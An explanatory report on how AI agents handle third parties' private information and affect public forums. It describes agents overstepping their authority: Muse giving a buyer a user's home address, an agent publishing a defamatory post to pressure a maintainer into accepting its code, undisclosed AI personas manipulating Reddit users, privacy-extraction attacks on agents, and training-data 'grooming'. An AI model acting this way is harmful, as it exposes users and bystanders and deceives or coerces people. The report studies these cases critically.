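Suppose another guest's agent then suggests a sushi bar, which makes the disclosure decision harder. Mentioning Ben's chemotherapy would end the discussion at once, and a model trained to be helpful may well do so, although "Anna would prefer somewhere else" would also work. Even "one guest can't eat raw fish" could reveal too much if the other guests have noticed that Ben looks unwell.

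Contextual integrity doesn't settle every case. Ben might be glad for close friends to know. There is also no established norm about whether a person who confides in Anna by message has agreed to inform her agent or the company that runs it.

### The address Muse gave to a buyer

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's address. Within a day, the buyer came to his house late at night. Robb knew nothing about the visit, but when the buyer arrived, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

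The account comes from Robb, who posted screenshots of the exchange. Meta contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong. Soon afterwards, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating, and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had.

Sellers often give buyers an address for a pickup, so neither the recipient nor the type of information was unusual. The problem was the terms on which the address was shared, because a seller would normally expect to agree to the visit first and to be home for it. Treating all addresses as secret would have prevented the incident, but also ordinary pickups.

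### Files on the people in a user's life

TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reviewed Muse's internal instructions and found that the agent maps its users' contacts, including people who don't use Muse. The agent also shares anonymised insights across its system. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) cites a WIRED report that the instructions call for a "page" on each person in a user's life. Hourly updates cover the person's relationships, their history and ways the user could strengthen the connection.

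These instructions are good evidence of what Meta built Muse to do. They don't show how full or accurate a typical page is, or whether anyone at Meta reads it. An agent needs some record of a friend's diet to plan a dinner that suits them, but the word "vegetarian" would be enough. A personal history updated every hour goes much further than that.

Meta says that users have full control over which apps they connect and that each agent runs in its own virtual machine. Neither protection gives the people described in the pages any control. The virtual machine separates Anna's agent from other users' agents, but it doesn't stop her agent from repeating what Ben told her when it writes to the other guests.

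### Bank balances and Signal messages

*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, Reuters, 2026) describes more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about unwanted actions by Muse. One employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it added balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the figures belonged to someone else. Other employees received messages about childcare requests and product orders that weren't theirs.

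The posts show that employees saw such messages, but Reuters could not determine whether the data was real or invented. Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, invented by the model, and that Meta had already dealt with them. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team gave colleagues a fuller explanation in early November, saying that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions and that the model appeared to be inventing messages in response.

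*This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) goes further and calls the messages confirmed hallucinations. That seems too strong, since the explanation comes from Meta and Reuters could not verify it. Meta's explanation is still plausible, and the exact amounts don't count against it, because a language model can generate a balance to the cent as easily as a round number. Meta is in the best position to check, by searching other users' data for the same two figures.

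The evidence on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, is stronger. An employee reported that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's Signal message, although she didn't recall giving it access. Reuters tested whether Muse could read such messages, working with Signal employees and the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. On an Android phone, Muse got the text through its permission to read notifications. On a Mac, it used accessibility and screenshot tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

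Signal encrypts messages between devices, but the phone decrypts them for the owner to read, and an agent with access to the screen or notifications can then read them too. Meta says Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant, and that Android users must opt in to notification access, but one employee said Muse had notification access by default. The two statements may describe different versions, since Meta says employees test versions that the public doesn't have. Even someone who chooses to let an app read notifications may not realise that these include private messages from a sister.

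### Shared chats and the Montana investigation

Meta suspended a feature for sharing Muse chats after another exposure. Washenko (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, that researchers had accessed 6,800 shared chats, some of which included internal company documents. Outsiders clearly reached real conversations in this case, but the weakness was in how Meta handled sharing, not in what a model disclosed.

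On 23 November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multi-state investigation into Muse. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that his office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents that often comes before a decision on whether to sue. The demand covers Meta's use of data from Muse users, any profiles of people in those users' lives, minors' use of Muse, and age checks. The announcement didn't name the other states. Meta has 30 days to respond, so its answer is due in late December.

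The investigation concerns possible breaches of Montana's consumer protection law and has not established any. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* describes an allegation that bank balances leaked between accounts through shared chat links. The article appears to merge two separate matters, because the employee who saw the balances said they turned up unprompted in his own chat.

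### Experiments on leakage

To measure how often agents reveal too much, several research groups have given them invented secrets and recorded what they pass on. News reports can't show how often this happens, because ordinary exchanges don't make the news.

*MAGPIE* (Juneja et al., 2025) tested groups of agents on 200 tasks that they had to solve together. Each agent held private information, which the tasks were designed to make hard to withhold because it was useful for reaching an agreement. No agent was trying to extract the others' secrets. Even when explicitly told not to reveal the sensitive information, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of it and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%.

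*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested a situation closer to Muse's. A personal assistant dealt with an outside company's agent over travel, property or insurance, and the outside agent slipped requests for unnecessary details into plausible conversation. Across seven models and 611 privacy attacks, the success rate reached 88% in the worst case. Stronger models tended to leak more, perhaps because they used more of the user's information. If so, better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

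Checking only an agent's final output can also miss many leaks. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in scenarios from health, finance, law and business. When several agents worked together, private information reached the final output in 27.2% of cases, compared with 43.2% for a single agent. But it appeared in the agents' messages to one another in 68.8% of cases. If agents exchanged those messages in a shared work channel, everyone with access to the channel could read them.

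The wording of a request also affects what an agent reveals. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing OpenClaw agents that had email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. One agent refused to give out a Social Security number contained in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it did so without removing the number.

These rates aren't comparable, since one is a share of secrets, another a share of attacks and a third a share of test cases. None estimates how often Muse leaks something in an ordinary exchange, because the researchers put something to leak in every test. But the rates do show that instructing a model to keep a secret is weak protection.

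### How small risks add up

Even a low rate of leakage becomes serious for an agent that communicates all day. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each exchange has a 1% chance of revealing something it shouldn't. The chance that a single exchange is safe is 0.99, and if exchanges are independent, the chance that 200 in a row are safe is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

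An agent with ten exchanges a day would reach 200 in under three weeks. Cutting the risk per exchange to 0.1% lowers the total risk over 200 exchanges to 18%.

An agent uses the same model, memory and settings each time, so real exchanges are not independent. If one agent in ten had a fault and leaked in 10% of its exchanges, and the others never leaked, the average would still be 1%. But only about 10% of users would then suffer a leak over 200 exchanges, with about 20 leaks each. The 87% could therefore greatly overstate how many people are affected and understate how badly some of them are affected.

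Other people's behaviour also connects separate exchanges. An attacker who finds a successful wording can reuse it on every agent with the same model, and an agent that receives a secret can repeat it. Several harmless disclosures can also add up to a harmful one, which a count of leaks per exchange would miss. If Anna's agent tells one friend that Ben can't eat raw fish and another that he is busy at the hospital on Thursdays, the two friends can combine these facts to guess at his health.

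### People who never signed up

When Anna accepts Meta's terms, she can't consent for Ben. He may not know that she has an agent, which of his messages it has read, or what it has inferred from them. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, says people in his position can't opt out. Refusing to install Muse doesn't keep Ben out of its files. To avoid them, he would have to stop confiding in anyone who uses it.

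There are probably many such people. By late October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse, or about one in 40 of the population. Someone with 150 contacts there would have about four Muse users among them on average, although many users will not have connected their messages.

People have always kept address books and diaries about their friends, but an agent can also infer an illness from a series of calendar entries and write to strangers. It places the resulting file on a large company's computers, much as email companies already store both sides of a correspondence. Ben has no relationship with Anna's agent and no obvious way to correct a mistake in that file. Even so, asking every contact for permission before using an agent would be unworkable.

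Meta faced this problem in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when a quiz app on Facebook collected data about the friends of people who installed it. Most of those friends had never used the app. Yildirim notes that on 21 October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers in connection with the scandal. Meta said it would appeal.

Stronger privacy for users could make it harder for their contacts to see or correct what agents record about them. If Meta encrypts Anna's data with a key that only she holds, as it has promised, its staff can't read her agent's page on Ben, show it to him or delete an error from it, so he would have to ask Anna.

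### What the remedies cost

Limiting what an agent can read is the most reliable way to prevent leaks, since it can't reveal data it has never seen. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian et al., 2024) tested a design in which one component selected the data needed for the task and passed only that data to the model that talked to outsiders. An attack that manipulated the context cut the share of user data an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected from 94% to 45%, while the restricted design protected 97%.

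The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what a task needs. Without access to Anna's messages, her agent would not learn about Ben's diet unless she entered it herself, and it might book the sushi bar. Some companies also restrict agents' access to their services. JPMorgan Chase won't let agents into customers' accounts, Ma reports, which protects bank data but prevents agents from paying bills from those accounts. Restrictions work best when they are set from the start. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that a user who connects a credit card exposes its past transactions within seconds, and that withdrawing access later doesn't take back what the agent has seen.

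**Approval before disclosure** would probably have kept the buyer away from Robb's house if the request showed the exact message and its recipient. But at 15 seconds each, approving 200 exchanges would take Anna 50 minutes, and she would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. An agent could instead ask only about sensitive facts. Software can recognise most addresses and account numbers by their format, but it takes a model to notice that "no raw fish since the treatment started" concerns someone's health, and that model may make the same mistake as the one writing the message. Approval also protects Ben only as far as Anna considers his interests.

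**Separate memories** would store what Anna learns from each contact separately, so that an agent writing to one guest could not draw on another guest's messages. Muse has a page for each person, but this doesn't separate the memories, because the pages sort information by whom it describes and the same agent can read them all. Real separation would prevent many accidental disclosures, but it would also make the agent much less useful. It couldn't notice that two friends are free on the same evening, or choose a restaurant that suits both Ben and a guest with a nut allergy. A designer could let the agent share limited facts between memories, such as "no raw fish" without a name or reason, but some part of the system would then have to read Ben's message and decide which facts to share.

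## How agents change public discussion in forums shared with people

A personal agent usually messages one recipient, but everyone who reads a public thread can see an agent's posts, and they may mistake them for another person's opinion. On Moltbook this matters little, because the other accounts are supposed to be agents too. On Reddit, or on GitHub, where programmers review one another's code, an agent can take up people's time, change their minds or damage someone's reputation.

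### Volume

The simplest effect is extra work for volunteers. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He says coding agents have caused a surge of low-quality contributions that strains the volunteers' ability to review them. The project now requires that any new code involve a person who understands the changes.

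Agents strain a project's reviewers because reviewing a change takes more of people's time than having an agent submit it. Suppose ten people each run an agent that submits two changes a day, and each change takes half an hour to review. The project then needs ten hours of reviewing a day, while the ten operators may spend no time at all.

People can scroll past what they don't want to read, so posting more doesn't guarantee an audience. In Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, which relied on human operators, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an example of limits that AI could help overcome. Agents would make such a campaign cheaper, but showing more posts to the same 1% of users probably wouldn't change many votes.

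### Apparent consensus

Agents can change a discussion even when they reach few readers, if those readers come away with a false idea of what everyone else thinks. Suppose 40 people in a town's forum discuss a new cycle lane, with 20 in favour and 20 against. One operator adds 60 agents that all support it. Now 80% of the 100 accounts in the thread support the lane, though the people are still evenly split. Ten agents would have raised apparent support to 60%, and 160 would have raised it to 90%.

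Agreement is useful evidence only if people reach their views separately. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each person independently gets it right 60% of the time. Each extra voice on one side then multiplies the odds that this side is right by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). If 40 people split evenly, the odds are even. If one operator then adds 60 agents to one side, the odds in its favour would be about 37 billion to one if all the voices were independent. But the agents express one operator's view, so they should count as one voice at most, which makes the odds at most 1.5 to one. Readers don't calculate these odds, but they do take broad agreement as a sign that something is true. In The Debrief's *Malicious AI swarms could hijack democracy and may even go unnoticed*, Kevin Leyton-Brown, who co-wrote the paper on AI swarms, likewise says that democratic debate depends on "the independence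 of voices".

Experiments give some idea of how people react to a group of agents. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed one factual and one value-based question with three agents in a group chat. For some participants, all three agents argued against them throughout. For others, one agent opposed them and two took their side. For the rest, two agents started on their side but switched to the opposing side one after the other.

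On factual questions, unanimous opposition changed people's opinions fastest and furthest, but the differences were small on questions of value. Lee and Lee conclude that agreement among agents influences people independently of what the agents say. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because participants who faced three opponents also read three sets of opposing arguments, while those who faced one read a single set and had two agents backing them. Some participants became more committed to their original view when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, because they suspected coordinated pressure. An operator who adds 60 near-identical supporters to a thread could therefore put readers off.

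In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of agents in groups of 24. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired players each described the same abstract shape and then saw how closely their descriptions matched. The researchers scored consensus by how similar everyone's final descriptions were, with 1 meaning identical.

| Agents | People | Consensus at the end |
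|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

A few agents slightly strengthened agreement among people, and a moderate number disrupted it. With 18 agents, the group agreed strongly again, but it adopted the agents' way of describing things. People in mostly human groups had settled on descriptions such as a sitting rabbit, whereas this group listed triangles and squares. The six people in it used the shared description but reported agreeing with it less than people in the group with three agents did.

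This is good evidence that people can adopt a group's language without being convinced by it. It is weaker evidence about politics, because the aim of the game was to match a partner, nobody had a stake in what to call the shape, and the result for the highest share of agents is based on six people. The agents also weren't campaigning for anything. They pulled the group in one direction because they shared a language model and so started with similar descriptions. In a real forum, many unconnected users with the same assistant could have a similar effect without any operator intending it.

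### The University of Zurich's undisclosed test

On r/changemyview, a Reddit community, people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies there from about 34 accounts without telling users or moderators. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments, and 1,532 of them later became public.

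*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For each post, the software generated sixteen possible replies, used a language model to choose the best through a tournament, and posted it after a random delay. Some replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained further on comments that had won deltas. Others drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their past posts. According to iAfrica, the models' instructions falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

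According to iAfrica, the researchers' draft found the AI comments three to six times as persuasive as people's, measured by deltas, which users award publicly to acknowledge that a comment changed their view. This doesn't show that a typical AI comment is more persuasive than a typical human one, because the software posted only the best of sixteen attempts. Nobody checked whether the changes of mind lasted. People who post on r/changemyview have also asked for counterarguments, which makes them easier to persuade than most.

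False identities may also have made the comments more persuasive. The accounts posed as people such as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the released comments claimed an identity and 65% appealed to personal experience. Readers who believe a commenter is a trauma counsellor have a reason to defer to them apart from the argument itself. But 75% of the comments also cited outside sources, so much of the persuasion may have come from ordinary evidence.

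The comments that used personal details aren't marked in the released data, so it can't be used to determine whether tailoring made a difference. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a separate randomised trial in which a language model with personal information changed people's attitudes more than human opponents did. The advantage shrank when the model didn't have that information.

The researchers told the moderators about the test on 17 March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports both sides' arguments. The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They also said they had checked every comment for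 harm before posting it. The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people without asking them, instead of just observing them. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion using a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on its users.

The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the study had yielded important insights at minimal risk. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the test "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action. The university then said the researchers would not publish and that it would review such studies more strictly, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

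The researchers had a point about disclosure, since people may respond differently to a comment they know comes from an AI. But that doesn't explain why the researchers couldn't have asked the moderators, or why the accounts needed to claim to be survivors of sexual assault. Those claims evidently passed the check for harm.

### Persuasion when people know it is an AI

Researchers can measure AI persuasion on people who have consented to a study. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) recruited 1,500 UK adults, who each had a short chat with a bot that argued for a policy. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

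| What participants saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the bot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, whereas revealing the bot's aim roughly halved the effect. The label may have made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group, including the one with no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Forum readers often don't know when a post comes from an AI, so a label might matter more there. The rises are less certain than the differences between groups, because everyone talked to the bot and some of the increase could come from answering the same questions twice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which people had been easy to persuade in an earlier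 study.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI could change behaviour as well as attitudes, but that the approaches that changed attitudes most weren't reliably the ones that changed behaviour most. Across eight persuasion strategies, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.18, though eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate link. Even so, a 13-point rise in support should not be read as a forecast of votes.

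### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib. Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the request under the project's rule on human involvement. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh calls the roughly 1,100-word post defamatory and says it was an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent later posted an apology but left the original post online.

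The operator came forward anonymously some days afterwards. Shambaugh published the operator's account and the agent's persona file, SOUL.md, in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. By that account, the operator had told the agent to:

- find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software and submit the fixes
- run a blog and write on it often about its work
- schedule its own reminders and handle replies itself

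When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent to "act more professional".

SOUL.md described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to hold strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not back down if it was right. The agent was also told not to be obnoxious or leak private information, but everything else was allowed. The file included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared, so the agent may have written some of its own combative persona.

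None of this is an instruction to attack Shambaugh, and the operator denies giving one or having read the post beforehand. But the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", where the context suggests that the operator meant "did not".

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand. His evidence includes 59 hours of continuous activity and long, researched posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have written them. This makes the third possibility unlikely, but it is weak evidence for or against the second, since an operator can request an attack in one sentence and software will still write it quickly. For the 5%, he also cites an early estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of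 Moltbook's activity. That appears to be Li's figure for accounts with uneven timing, and uneven timing doesn't show who wrote the posts.

The operator's account is plausible, but there are no full logs to confirm it. Even if it is true, the operator gave a combative agent a public blog, told it not to ask before responding, and kept it running for six days after the attack. If the agent had been required to ask first, a person could have stopped the post in a moment.

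### The argument about AI swarms

In a paper later published in Science, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues worry about many such agents acting together. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

Platforms often catch networks of fake accounts because the accounts behave too similarly. AI agents that vary their wording and posting times would be harder to spot. They could also map a community, learn what its members care about, test many versions of a message, and spread the most successful ones. Over months, they might become familiar members whose agreement looks spontaneous. The same accounts could harass a journalist or politician, and monitoring teams might not recognise the campaign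 until its target had withdrawn from public life.

Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank posts, earn money and moderate. A later paper with the same lead author, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), reports no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. It sorts AI campaigns into four levels, which help to separate what has happened from what might happen.

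| Level | What it involves | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | People use AI to write or translate messages | Documented in state-backed campaigns |
| Coordinated personas | Many accounts with distinct identities, mostly under human direction | Components documented |
| Adaptive campaign | Agents change messages and targets with less supervision | No clear evidence at scale |
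| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change the campaign's intermediate aims | Speculative |

The October paper cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no detectable loss of credibility. It also cites a report on a pro-government network on X in Rwanda that used AI. In the Zurich test, undisclosed personas operated in a real forum for months, but researchers reviewed every comment, so the test fell well short of a swarm. The paper predicts that operations combining people and AI will come before autonomous ones, because people can supply local knowledge, established accounts and a reputation. That seems the better forecast for the next few years, since a campaign that already has human staff gains little by removing them all.

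The paper focuses on Africa, where a swarm can't reach many people directly. It cites estimates that 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide, and radio is still the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries. But those online include journalists, officials and politicians. If they mistake 80% support in a thread for public opinion, a radio programme may repeat it to listeners who never saw the thread and can't examine the accounts. Models write less convincingly in many African languages, which hampers attackers, but moderation software also works less well in those languages.

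### When agents' text returns as information

Text posted in a forum can outlast the discussion. A search engine may return it to a person or a chatbot within days, or a developer may include it in the training data for a new model.

Some people already appear to be trying to influence language models by publishing text for them to be trained on. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues infer that the sites are meant mainly for the software that collects text for language models, and call the tactic "LLM grooming". Their inference is reasonable, but the sites' poor design and low traffic don't show that the network has changed any model.

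The October paper cites stronger evidence that such text can affect models trained on it. Researchers found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. When they trained open models on more of it, the models became more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. This evidence covers only state media that editors and officials shaped. Text from agents in forums could have a similar effect, depending on how much of it developers collect and how well they filter it.

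Press coverage can also bring errors into the discussion. According to The Shamblog, an Ars Technica reporter used AI that fabricated quotes in coverage of the matplotlib case. A later reader could easily mistake those quotes for real ones, and a model trained on the article could easily repeat them as real.

Moltbook posts have spread beyond the site through screenshots, which carried the strangest ones to a large audience. They could also enter AI training data, because Zerhoudi and colleagues have published a collection of 1.3 million posts that anyone can download. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that over 80% of the links shared on Moltbook pointed to the platform's own infrastructure. Links to sources such as Wikipedia were extremely rare. These findings mainly show that the site's discussions drew little on outside sources, and they don't measure how often people or programs copied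 text out of Moltbook.

### Why it is hard to count agents

Claims about how much of the internet is "bots" often mix up the share of accounts, the share of comments and the share of what people read. In the cycle-lane thread, agents hold 60% of the accounts. If each agent posts three comments for every one from a person, agents write 180 of the 220 comments, or 82%. Their share of what people read could be much lower or higher, depending on which comments the site puts at the top.

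Results also depend on how agents are identified. Searching for duplicate text and matching schedules finds crude networks of coordinated accounts but misses agents that vary their wording and posting times. Estimates of AI-written text don't measure the number of agent accounts, because a classifier that recognises AI writing would also count a person who used a chatbot to polish a comment, and could miss an agent with a distinctive style.

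Users' impressions are a poor guide to whether agents are present, because people can miss agents or suspect them where there are none. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article asserted that Reddit is "basically 95% bots" but gave no method. The researchers who ran the Zurich test said that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

Researchers have already had to adjust to uncertainty about whether people or AI wrote a post. *AI-human hybrid conversations* used Reddit data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as its human comparison, because its researchers could be more confident that people had written it.

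### Agents that answer neglected comments

The same study, from November 2026, gives the best evidence that agents can improve a shared discussion. Its researchers put 221 students from a US university into nine discussion threads about Thanksgiving over four days. Three threads had only people, three also had general-purpose agents, and three also had agents with written personas. In the threads with agents, one of four agents got a chance to reply after every two human comments. All students learned at the start that AI might take part, but the agents were not labeled.

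| Outcome | People only | General agents | Persona agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other people, per participant | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Participants who posted again | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Felt heard, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Would take part again, from 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

Far fewer comments went unanswered, partly because the agents' job was to reply. A more interesting result is that general agents made people feel more heard. Yet they didn't make people more likely to post again, and people wrote fewer replies to one another when these agents were present. Although the overall rate of return hardly changed, the researchers say that AI replies keep people involved if they arrive within five minutes, while the person is still there. The timing they observed fits this, but it could also arise because people who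 stay longer are more likely both to see a quick reply and to post again.

People's comments also became more varied when agents took part. The average similarity between comments fell from 0.40 to about 0.30, and people talked more about games, films and other holidays. With only three threads in each condition, one unusual thread could account for much of this drop. The topic was also friendly, and agents might have a different effect on an argument about immigration.

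Persona agents used the first person in 94% of their comments, often to tell personal stories. These stories, such as memories of Thanksgiving, were invented, like the identities in the Zurich test. Unlike the users in the Zurich test, the students had agreed to a study in which AI might take part. A support forum that used persona agents to reply to lonely people would need to decide whether kind but invented stories are acceptable. General agents mostly avoid this problem by asking questions, and they did better at making people feel heard.

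The study's findings about politeness come from a simulation in which the researchers had GPT-5.2 continue 120 real Reddit threads and compared the results with people's comments. The simulated comments were more positive and scored about 0.03 for toxicity, against 0.11 for people's. They were also more repetitive, with an average similarity of 0.54 for general agents and 0.46 for persona agents, compared with 0.23 for people. When the researchers selected female personas more often in technology threads, the agents talked more about usability and caregiving, but the range of ideas didn't widen.

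Those simulated discussions included no people, so they don't show that agents make human arguments more polite. They also don't show that personas represent the groups they imitate. If a forum added simulated women to a thread, those personas might raise topics that real women care about, or only topics that a model associates with women.

### Whether people trust each other less

Agents could also affect a forum simply because people know they might be there. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, raised this concern about r/changemyview after the Zurich test. The community exists to change people's minds, and its members may be less open to that if they suspect they are arguing with software. One Retraction Watch reader predicted that they would become "unpersuadable" if AI comments became common.

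In the Thanksgiving study, 61% of students in the threads with only people wrongly thought that someone there was an AI. In the threads with agents, nearly the same share (64% to 66%) suspected an AI. The students who were wrong still rated their comfort at 5.5 out of 7, which suggests that suspicion does little harm in a low-stakes chat. But every student had heard that AI might take part, so the study can't show how the warning affected trust.

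In the shape-description game, Chen and colleagues found that people were generally less willing to adopt a description from a partner they judged to be an AI. If that judgement causes the reluctance, people mistaken for agents lose influence too. But people may instead label a partner an AI because they dislike the description. In the group with 18 agents, the reluctance disappeared and even reversed, though that result again comes from six people.

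False accusations are another problem, and the comments under Shambaugh's post contain a possible example. One reader complained that AI agents were using the page to promote their code. A reply under the name of one commenter who had promoted such code called this defamation. The reply acknowledged that AI had generated the earlier comment but said the commenter was human. A person who posts AI-generated comments is hard to classify as simply "person" or "agent", and readers have no easy way to settle such cases.

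Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect widespread doubt to push people into private groups, and to make both readers and ranking software rely more on follower counts and verification badges. Celebrities and established outlets would then gain attention at the expense of ordinary users. Private groups may have better conversations, but their members meet fewer people who disagree with them.

Loss of trust probably won't affect all forums equally. Another reader of Retraction Watch described a small Reddit group about a 15-year-old video game and had no doubt that its members were people, because the reader had come to know many of them well. Trust there comes from repeated contact. On r/changemyview, people often argue with strangers they may never meet again, so they have much less evidence that the other person is human.

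## Rules and platform design for agents among people

A rule that made every agent identify itself would tell forum members when they are talking to software. It wouldn't tell them who runs the agent, and neither fact would tell a seller whether the agent may spend its user's money. Rules for agents can answer four separate questions:

- Is this account an agent?
- Who runs it?
- What may it do for that person?
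- Who pays if it causes harm?

Answering one of these often doesn't help with the others. According to National Law Review, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's agent had violated the conventions software uses to identify itself to websites. Amazon could make that complaint even if users had approved everything the agent did.

### Signed identities and delegation

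An agent identifier is a name or number that belongs to one agent. An issuer can sign the identifier to stop other software from using it. The issuer keeps a secret number, called the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software combines the private key with a description of the agent to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the issuer signed exactly that description.

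Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for messages between different companies' agents, uses this method. Each agent has an Agent Card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and version 1.0 of the protocol added signatures to these cards. *AI代理2026社交網絡* (張, 2026), a commentary on a Taiwanese news site, points out that a signed card shows who issued an agent but not whose instructions the agent is currently following. The article gets Moltbook's launch date wrong by several months, but this point follows from how signatures work.

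Suppose an agent whose card carries Meta's signature offers a seller $500 for a bicycle. The signature shows that Meta issued the agent. If Meta has also checked that Anna owns the agent and put her name on the card, the seller knows whose agent it is. But the card doesn't show whether Anna set a limit of $300, whether she withdrew her permission an hour ago, or whether a malicious post caused the agent to make the offer.

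A delegation credential covers some of what the card leaves out. It is a statement Anna signs, for instance that this agent may buy one bicycle for up to $300 before Friday. The seller checks her signature, the limit, the date and whether she has cancelled the credential. In the EU, people may be able to keep such statements in a Digital Identity Wallet, an app for official credentials. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest using these wallets to verify an agent's identity and authorisations, but don't require it.

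Delegation credentials can fail in several ways. Suppose Anna's agent may spend $300 and gives two helper agents permission to spend $200 each. Each permission is within her limit, but together the helpers can spend $400. Checking signatures won't reveal the problem, so someone has to keep a running total of the spending. If sellers download the list of cancelled credentials once an hour, an agent can keep using a credential for up to an hour after Anna cancels it. Stopping an agent halfway through a task may also leave her with a hotel booking but no flight.

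Many services rely on access tokens, which can also be stolen. A stolen token often works for whoever holds it, as the API keys in Moltbook's exposed database did. In September, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST (2026)), though these cover online services in general, not agents specifically.

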